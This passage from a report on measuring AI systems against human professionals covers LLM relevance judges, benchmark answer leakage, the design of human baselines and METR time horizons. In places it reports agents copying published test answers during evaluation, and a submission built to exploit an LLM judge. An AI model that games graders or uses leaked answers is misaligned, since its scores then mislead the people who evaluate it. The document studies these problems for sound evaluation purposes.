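*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for using language models to judge relevance. The study used data from TREC 2024, in which 19 research teams submitted 77 sets of search results. A tool called UMBRELA used GPT-4o to rate how well each passage answered a query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (devoted to answering it). Experienced NIST assessors judged the passages for 27 of the queries in the traditional way.

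GPT-4o's judgments put the search systems in much the same order as the human assessors' did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders, was 0.89. The order therefore differed for only 5 or 6 of every 100 pairs. However, GPT-4o was more lenient. Of about 330 passages per query, it gave the lowest rating to 108, while the assessors gave it to 172. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the automatic judgments could replace human ones for ranking systems in tests of this kind.

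*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objects that the high agreement comes largely from weak systems, which any judge can tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20 systems, the ones that matter in a comparison with professionals, tau fell to 0.51, meaning that the two methods ranked about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. People judged only 27 queries, so some of this disagreement may be noise.

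Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model that can judge relevance can also choose the search results, so a developer can build the judge into the search system. Clarke's team submitted results designed to do this, which ranked 5th by the automatic judgments and 28th by the human ones. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's ratings to reorder every team's results. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA judged them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

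In the same simulation, human judges found that reordering the results with UMBRELA consistently improved them. A model's judgments can therefore be very useful for finding documents but unsuitable for grading a system that relies on them.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how model judges rank systems well overall but agree less with people on individual queries. In earlier tests on Brazilian Portuguese documents, model and human judgments produced similar rankings on several measures, but not on precision and recall for the first ten results. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that models generally judge relevance better than crowd workers do. But when El Assadi and colleagues used nine models, including GPT-5, as annotators, the models averaged 76.1% on tasks where people averaged 81.2%.

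*LLMs as Assessors* supports a proposed compromise in which models decide the cases they are confident about and people decide the rest. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may not work with small models. All four models tested rated passages too high far more often than too low. On one set of yes-or-no judgments, Qwen-3-8B accepted 20.6% of the passages against the human verdict and wrongly rejected 6.1%. The models were almost as confident when wrong as when right. They are much smaller than GPT-4o, and stronger models may well be less confident when wrong.

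A lenient judge can also distort recall. Suppose a librarian finds 80 of 100 relevant documents, and the judge wrongly counts another 50 as relevant. If the librarian returned only five of those 50, measured recall falls from 80% to 85/150, or 57%, because the 45 documents the librarian correctly left out are counted as misses. An AI searcher as lenient as the judge would have returned more of them and scored higher.

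Better instructions can reduce such errors. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that models judge relevance better when given a full description of what the searcher needs rather than just a short query. A safer way to compare an AI system directly with a professional is to combine the documents each found and have experts judge them without knowing who found which. The experts would also need to check a sample of the rest of the collection, as Blair and Maron's lawyers did, to look for documents that both had missed.

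## Test answers in training data and on the web

The benchmark scores in the last three sections are evidence of skill only if the AI systems had to work out the answers. But researchers built many of these tests from public web pages, which AI developers also use as training data and which agents can search during a test.

### How answers leak

Test answers get into training data most directly through public code. Once programmers have repaired a fault, later copies of the project usually contain the repair. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models that runs up to September 2023. The collection contains all 12 of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the official repairs.

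Models also train on writing about the code. Release notes, bug discussions and papers about the benchmark can all describe a fix, so a model can learn what changed without training on the changed code. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test with questions written from published case reports. A model may have trained on those reports even though the questions are new to it.

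Other leaks happen during the test. An agent that searches the web can find a page that gives the question and its answer, and the computer that runs the test can hold leftover files that contain the answer, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. These leaks depend on which tools the agent has and how it uses them, so a benchmark can leak in one run and not in the next. Angulo and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a score to record the leaks in that run. They examined 21 documents released by seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers, and none addressed every kind of leak.

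Some tasks include the answer in their own text. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 repairs by an agent based on GPT-4, where about a third of the issues contained the complete solution. This makes the test easier but would help a professional as much as an AI system.

### How much a leak adds to a score

A simple formula gives the effect of a leak:

observed score = (1 − c) × s + c × m

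Leaked answers raise a system's score by c × (m − s), where c is the share of tasks whose answers have leaked, m is the system's pass rate on those tasks, and s is its pass rate on unseen tasks. For example, if c = 0.3, m = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the observed score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62%, which is 12 percentage points above the system's real pass rate of 50%.

A stronger system gains less from the leak because it would have solved more of the leaked tasks anyway. If s is 0.85 and the other values stay the same, the observed score is 86.5%, and the leak adds only 1.5 points.

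The formula treats leaked and unseen tasks as equally hard. If the leaked tasks are easier, m will be higher than s even when memorization has no effect, and the formula will overstate the effect of the leak.

### OpenAI's memorisation test

OpenAI began to suspect a leak in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then included it in its solution.

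Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. But they don't clearly show that the score overstates GPT-5.2's skill, because flaws in the tests or descriptions made the tasks nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 may have been able to fix the code without help and needed its memory only to pass unfair tests.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the task description, the official repair and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and changed its approach after each reply. Another model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task in its questions.

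All three models reproduced some of the original repairs or task texts:

- Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task number django-11099 to reproduce the repair to Django's username check, the example followed earlier from issue to verdict. It even gave the correct line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django task and named the method and the exact condition that the repair had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. This example is weaker, because the repair consisted of deleting that passage, which was in the old code that every system receives during the test.

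OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks without saying how many there were, so its test shows that answers had leaked but doesn't give a value for c. Also, a model that produces a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not recall it when working on the bug itself.

### Recalling a task and guessing well

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to estimating c. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, and human experts checked its replies for details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but this includes just naming the right file. The models recalled code from the repair, or details of the tests, on more than 18% of the tasks. The value of c therefore depends heavily on what counts as a leak.

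A model may be able to name the right file without remembering the task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench, including well-known ones such as NumPy and pandas.

The 23-point gap suggests that the models had memorised some tasks, or at least knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well. But the 53% suggests that a model can often guess the file from how a project organises its code, as an experienced contributor could, and some projects have more predictable file names than others.

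### Comparing leaked tasks with unseen ones

The clearest test would compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. SWE-bench Verified is too old for this because most of its repairs date from before 2023. Wu and colleagues instead counted a task as leaked if the model appeared to have trained on the project and the repair was still in the project's code at the cutoff. They counted a task as unseen if later changes had removed the repair by then.

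Their results for the leading entry in October 2025, an agent called TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed, fit the formula:

| | Tasks | Solved | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probably leaked | 326 | 264 | 81.0% |
| Probably unseen | 174 | 130 | 74.7% |
| All | 500 | 394 | 78.8% |

The leak seems to explain only part of the 4.1-point gap between TRAE's pass rate on the whole benchmark (78.8%) and on the unseen tasks (74.7%), because the unseen tasks are also harder. About 14% of them would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the whole benchmark. If the unseen tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, TRAE would pass 77.6% of them, and the leak would add only 1.2 points.

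Across the best entries for each model, the relative drop on unseen tasks shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. That fits the formula, since a leak can add little to the score of a system with a high s.

They also report that leaks matter more on difficult tasks. In the one-to-four-hour group, the pass rates of all ten leading entries were at least a fifth lower on unseen tasks. But there were at most 25 such tasks. TRAE solved 9 of them, while its pass rate on the whole group would predict about 11. Seven of the ten entries used closely related Claude models, so their similar results add little evidence.

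The method can also miss leaks and wrongly count some tasks as "unseen", because a fix that had disappeared by the cutoff date may survive in an older copy of the project or in a discussion of the bug.

Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting passages near the fault without changing what the program does. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes, while rewording the issues made almost no difference.

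To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to follow, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models in the study. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, which supports familiarity as the explanation for the fall on the older tasks. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would have been about five tasks, which random variation could have masked.

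The experiment also doesn't separate memorised answers from general familiarity with a project. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same repair in both versions but took 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original. The agent could evidently solve the problem without the familiar names, but having them greatly reduced the searching it had to do.

### Web questions about recent facts

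*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses fresh tasks to test web search, and also tests people. Its 335 questions resemble those in BrowseComp, but each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Annotators who had not written the questions attempted both sets, using only web search and spending at least two hours before giving up.

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---:|---:|
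| People | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

People found the two sets about equally hard, but every AI system did much worse on the recent facts. GPT-5.4's lead over people shrank from 42 points to 12, and MiniMax M2.5 fell slightly behind people.

Much of the drop probably comes from ordinary knowledge rather than leaked test answers. A model trained on a large part of the web may already know who won an old soccer match. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, while no model reached 2% on LiveBrowseComp. LiveBrowseComp is therefore a better measure of how well a model can find new information, because BrowseComp scores partly reflect what the model already knows.

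This comparison is more favourable to people than BrowseComp's published scores, but it doesn't establish how professionals would do, because the annotators were not professional searchers. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers ran them without summarising old results, a step that raises scores in other scaffolds.

### Answers that agents find during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents find published answers. It tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and on two other tests. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent abandoned its own calculation and used the published answer.

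When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If we read this as 15 percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by only about half a point (0.03 × 15). That could change the ranking of two closely matched systems but could not explain a large lead over people. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, though they may have found answers elsewhere.

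Medical exam questions are much more widely available. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six medical benchmarks and estimated that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. On the worst affected benchmark, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

Their results for Google's Gemini Deep Research show that frequent leaks don't necessarily raise a score by much. On 100 medical exam questions, it opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so even if the leaks caused the whole difference, they added only two points.

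In 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for two models after an improved check found more answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. For Claude Opus 4.6 working as a team of agents, Anthropic found 11 such answers, blocked the sources and ran the questions again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also found 11 such answers. Five were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

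These corrections are tiny compared with the lead of about 60 points over OpenAI's trainers. But they cover only the leaks that Anthropic detected, and its earlier check had missed some. They also don't remove the advantage of already knowing the facts, which *LiveBrowseComp* suggests is much larger.

### Defences and their costs

Private tasks keep the questions and answers off the web. OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval as an example, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks, and researchers found many of the flaws in public benchmarks through outside checks. According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test prevents only direct exposure to the questions. It can still fail if the model has trained on the sources behind them or if an agent finds the answers during the test.

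Fresh tasks more reliably avoid the problem of answers in training data, but they soon become outdated. For each *LiveBrowseComp* question, reviewers checked the evidence, looked for other valid answers and confirmed that older sources would not suffice. Three more people then tried to solve it, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Every new edition requires paying for this work again. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare because the questions may differ in difficulty.

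Adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to a benchmark's files takes much less work. AI developers can use it to recognise the files and leave them out of training data. This works only if developers filter for the string, and the filter will miss copies or discussions that omit it. A string in the benchmark's files also can't keep SWE-bench's official repairs out of training data, because the repairs are also in the projects' own public code. OpenAI advises putting benchmark files behind a password as well.

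Blocking websites during a test also takes little effort, but nobody can list every page that might contain an answer. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when the agent Valyu attempted 100 medical exam questions, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On a different test, with questions written from PubMed articles, the leakage rate was 78%.

Han and colleagues tried limiting searches to pages published before a benchmark's release. This depends on accurate page dates and can remove useful later sources along with the leaked answers. A fixed document collection, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, gives researchers full control over what an agent can find, but it doesn't test the agent on the live web.

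Rewriting old tasks lets researchers keep a familiar benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, the models processed 2.4 to 3.6 times as much input text per task, which makes each test more expensive. People also had to check samples of the rewritten tasks to confirm they still described the same problem. Renaming everything in Django removes an advantage that an experienced Django programmer would have too, so a fair comparison would also give the professional the disguised version.

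### When prior knowledge is fair

Professionals also rely on what they already know. A maintainer who has worked on Django for ten years remembers past bugs and knows which file to open, and employers pay for that experience. Their job includes looking things up, and a programmer who finds and adapts a sound published fix usually saves the client money.

High scores on famous public projects are hard to generalise to other work. Knowing how Django is organised helps with fixing the next Django bug, but remembering the official fix for an old one does not. On a company's private code, the employees may even have the advantage, because they know the code and the model was not trained on it. The scores may therefore overstate how well a system would do against those employees.

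Some of the AI victories cannot come from leaked answers. The organisers of the 2026 AtCoder finals wrote new problems, and OpenAI's system had no internet access during the contest. Published answers also could not have affected the first BrowseComp comparison, because OpenAI tested Deep Research and the trainers before the questions were public. Both Deep Research and the trainers may still have known some of the underlying facts.

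## Choosing and measuring the human professionals

A test with fresh tasks and a sound grader still needs a fair human score to compare with the AI system's. Who takes the test, what they earn, which tools they may use and how researchers combine their results can change whether the humans or the AI system score higher.

### Early claims of superhuman language skills

By 2023, the best AI systems had overtaken the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from and found the comparison unfair. On almost every task, the systems answered the whole test, while people answered only a small sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered only 100, about 3% of the test.

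Pay also varied widely. The crowd workers who set the human score on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on six other tasks earned $23.75. The answer key also had mistakes. One passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key marks as true that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on similar questions may learn patterns that lead to the expected answer.

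Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Those systems are long out of date, but using a better model doesn't correct a poorly measured human score.

### Later audits

Wei and colleagues set out to replace such case-by-case complaints with a general method. They surveyed research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. From this they derived recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. They condensed these into a checklist and used it to assess the 115 published baselines on which they based their criticism of existing methods. They published their data, so other researchers can check the review or use the checklist to plan a new study.

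That verdict applies to AI evaluations in general, not just to those of programming and search. It also doesn't imply that people would usually do better in a sounder test, since some baselines, such as GAIA's, overstate human performance.

A newer audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 101 reports that introduced tests asking models about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit. The original studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the reports.

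Their own experiment shows why the missing details matter. They gave the same 960 questions about images to 20 models and to people under several conditions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists what a reader needs to know about a human baseline:

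- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI system's
- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use
- if there is no human baseline, why not, and what else the score can be compared with

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

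### Making a baseline, from recruitment to grading

The choice of people to test depends on the claim. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand sound, compares models with ordinary adults, so its 24 participants needed normal hearing but no special expertise. Testing a claim about programmers requires people who program for a living. OpenAI's BrowseComp trainers were not professional searchers, and *WorldAuditBench* (2026), in which current agents inspect 3D worlds and report on them, uses about ten doctoral students in computer science as its human comparison group.

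*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR study that introduced the time horizon, came much closer to testing professionals. It used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the researchers think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer.

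Recruiting locally can leave gaps in expertise. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT for about 40 strong mathematicians. Most came from the Boston area, where few people specialise in mathematical analysis.

A skill check keeps out people who can't do the work, but it also changes whom the score represents. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers who scored at or above the median in training went on to the real test. Dropping tasks that people fail has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 very short tasks and removed the five that more than one person had failed, leaving 66.

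People also need practice with the test's software. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A practice task beforehand would remove some of this delay, which has little to do with programming skill.

Even generous pay can distort measurements of human performance. METR offered its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, which also rewarded them for guessing quickly or giving up on a hard task and moving to one where they expected to earn more. METR would pay for up to eight hours per task, but it calculated the contractors' own time horizon to be only about an hour and a half, a figure it considers artificially low.

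*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much the comparison can depend on people's motivation. It sets the time horizon where the success rates of Claude and METR's contractors cross, which gives the absurd figure in the title. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, far from human level. The estimated date for AI reaching human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

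Researchers must also decide which tools people may use. METR barred its contractors from using AI on one large set of tasks but allowed it on a set of eight-hour machine learning projects. A baseline without AI represents what a person can do alone, while one with AI is closer to how many professionals now work. Either can be useful, but a study that uses both should report the results separately.

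Taking away ordinary tools is harder to justify. On V*, a test of small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, but Kang and colleagues measured 61% at best. The two scores come from different question sets and answer formats, so the comparison is rough. But Kang's participants couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see on the screen.

Graders should not know whose work they are marking. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although it compares only AI systems with one another. The researchers removed the names from the reports, shuffled the reports and gave graders explicit criteria for each score.

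The graders' expertise also matters. When METR had maintainers of its own code grade solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. *WorldAuditBench* applies the same standard to people and AI by having one judge grade all the reports with the same criteria. But the judge, GPT-6 Astra, is also one of the five models tested and might favour reports that resemble its own.

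### Newcomers and maintainers

Two equally experienced programmers can take very different amounts of time to make the same fix if only one of them knows the code. Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to handle a few real bugs and requests from METR's own software. On the four they could compare, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81, and both repairs were good enough to merge unchanged. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's repair still needed changes. The contractors often had to learn about the project's tools and techniques first, which a maintainer already knows. A maintainer can also judge whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

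So an agent that fixed the first fault in half an hour would be much faster than the contractor but much slower than the maintainer. The AI models in the experiment, which are now old, succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Four comparisons are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the gap is large enough to matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

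### How certain is a lead?

Suppose professionals solve 24 of 40 tasks (60%) and an AI system solves 29 (72.5%). The system leads by 12.5 percentage points, but another 40 tasks of the same kind might give a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance, is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) for a pass rate p on n tasks:

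professionals: √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) = 0.077

AI system: √(0.725 × 0.275 ÷ 40) = 0.071

difference: √(0.077² + 0.071²) = 0.105

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −8 to +33 points. The system could be far better than the professionals or somewhat worse. With the same pass rates, excluding zero from the interval would require about 110 tasks.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, as if each side had received its own random selection of tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels out when we compare them task by task. Suppose the results overlap like this:

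| | AI system solves | AI system fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professionals solve | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Professionals fail | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The two sides now differ on only nine tasks, and the interval is about −2 to +27. It still includes zero, but it is roughly 30% narrower without any more data. Researchers need the result for each task to make this calculation, which is one reason to publish those results along with the average.

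Using few people has the opposite effect. Suppose only four professionals produced the human score, with ten tasks each, and they solved 9, 7, 5 and 3. The total is still 24, but it depends heavily on which four people took part. Miller gives a correction for groups of related questions, such as several about one text. The same reasoning applies to tasks attempted by one person, and here the correction raises the standard error of the human score from 0.077 to 0.112. If we again treat the two sides as independent, the interval for the AI system's lead widens to about −13 to +38.

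Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They rely on an approximation that works well for thousands of tasks, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that it understates the uncertainty in small tests. With 100 tasks, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The correction for groups also understated the uncertainty in small tests.

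The approximation fails most obviously when professionals solve all or none of the tasks. If they solve all 20 tasks in a test, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if they could never fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

### Average, best or majority

In Epoch AI's mathematics contest, OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average human team but not the best one, so the verdict depends on which of the two is the standard. Eight teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI, and the winners received $1,000. The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, with individual teams ranging from 13% to 26%. o4-mini, now an old model, solved 22%.

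The teams together solved 35% of the problems, counting any that at least one team solved, which is well above the model's score. But this count gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. The average team score, in turn, probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimated human performance in the contest at 20% to 30%, between the average and combined scores.

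Picking the best person after the test also selects partly for luck. Suppose ten equally good professionals each attempt 40 tasks, with a 60% chance of solving each one. They will solve 24 on average, but the highest scorer will typically solve about 29, the same number as the AI system in the earlier example. To find out whether the top scorer really is better than the others, researchers need to test that person again on new tasks.

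A majority vote can combine professionals' judgments on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. If three professionals are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). An AI system that is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than each professional but less accurate than the majority. In practice, professionals make some of the same mistakes, so voting usually improves accuracy by less than this.

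SuperGLUE calculated human scores by averaging individuals' results on one task and taking a majority vote on most of the others, but its leaderboard showed these scores side by side. An average suits an employer who would give the work to one person. If several people would normally check the work, the AI should be compared with what they produce together.

### The cost of a good baseline

Longer tasks make these measurements expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours (2 × 50 × 32), or 80 full-time weeks, more than Kwa and colleagues needed for all of their 800-odd attempts. At $143.61 an hour, the figure they use for a Google engineer's salary, this would cost about $460,000, not counting failed attempts, recruitment or grading. Two attempts per task would still give only a rough idea of how much professionals differ.

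METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses an enlarged test with 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those tasks, and the rest of the times were estimates.

Estimates of how long a task will take can be badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so part of the difference reflects the advantage maintainers have from knowing it.

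A cheaper solution is to test people on a random sample of the tasks and compare them with the AI system on the same sample. *RAIL* did this with 640 of its roughly 6,000 questions and averaged the human and AI scores in the same way. A sample that is not random is much harder to use. Epoch AI's contest had a larger share of research-level problems than the full FrontierMath benchmark, and adjusting for this raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%. But the same adjustment predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, and its actual score was 19%.

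### Testing people who work with AI

Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests can be more realistic and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness, which matter only when a person is involved. Kulveit and colleagues add that benchmarks influence the direction of research, and that testing AI alone against people alone steers research towards replacing people.

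*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming tasks. Each of 45 participants attempted two tasks without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had up to an hour per task. The AI-only results come from Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.

| | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
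| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

The gain from adding AI is unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI system's own score is low because Luo and colleagues kept only types of task that leading models almost always failed. They also added repetitive work to slow down people without AI. The experiment shows that people and AI can succeed together on tasks where each usually fails alone, but it doesn't measure how often such tasks occur in a programmer's job.

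The participants were students and recent graduates who all regularly used coding agents. Some may have been out of practice at working without them, although Luo and colleagues note that students often program unaided in exams. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be able to solve some of the tasks alone.

Keeping such results up to date is also expensive. Researchers can compare a new model with an old human baseline by running the model on the same tasks. But to measure how well people work with the new model, they have to recruit people again and give them tasks they have not seen.

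## Time, cost and number of attempts

Every human baseline has a time limit, and changing that limit can change whether people or AI systems score higher. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with seven machine-learning engineering tasks. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular purpose). A program scores each solution, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong solution prepared beforehand.

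Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best AI agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Both sides could divide a large budget among several attempts and keep the best result.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---:|---|
| 2 hours | AI agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as AI agents |

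The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped them most when time was short. People benefited more than the agents did from additional time.

For the same eight hours, an agent run cost about $123 in model fees, while METR paid its experts an average of about $1,855, enough for 15 such runs. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that the experts could use language models.

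Both AI models are now obsolete, and people no longer reliably win when given more time. Dębiak won AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, but OpenAI's system won the two-day final in 2026. People also achieve more in the same time with newer models. In METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

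### How the time horizon works

RE-Bench compares people and AI under equal time limits. METR's time horizon instead rates an AI system by how long people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues first calculated it from 170 tasks, including those in RE-Bench, and METR later expanded the set to 228. A task might be to write a function or train a program to sort data into categories.

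People and AI systems receive the same instructions, and a program scores their solutions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR sets each task's human time. Typically about four software engineers attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurement, often since too few people had succeeded.

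METR then runs the AI system several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the AI system's chance of success. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. A more capable system has a higher a, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

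Suppose a system has a horizon of eight hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter, so its log-odds are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.8), or 86%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 86% |
| 4 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

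The horizon shrinks quickly if an employer needs more reliable work. On this curve, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 37 minutes, and 98% of the time on tasks of just over five minutes.

### Why eight hours is not a working day

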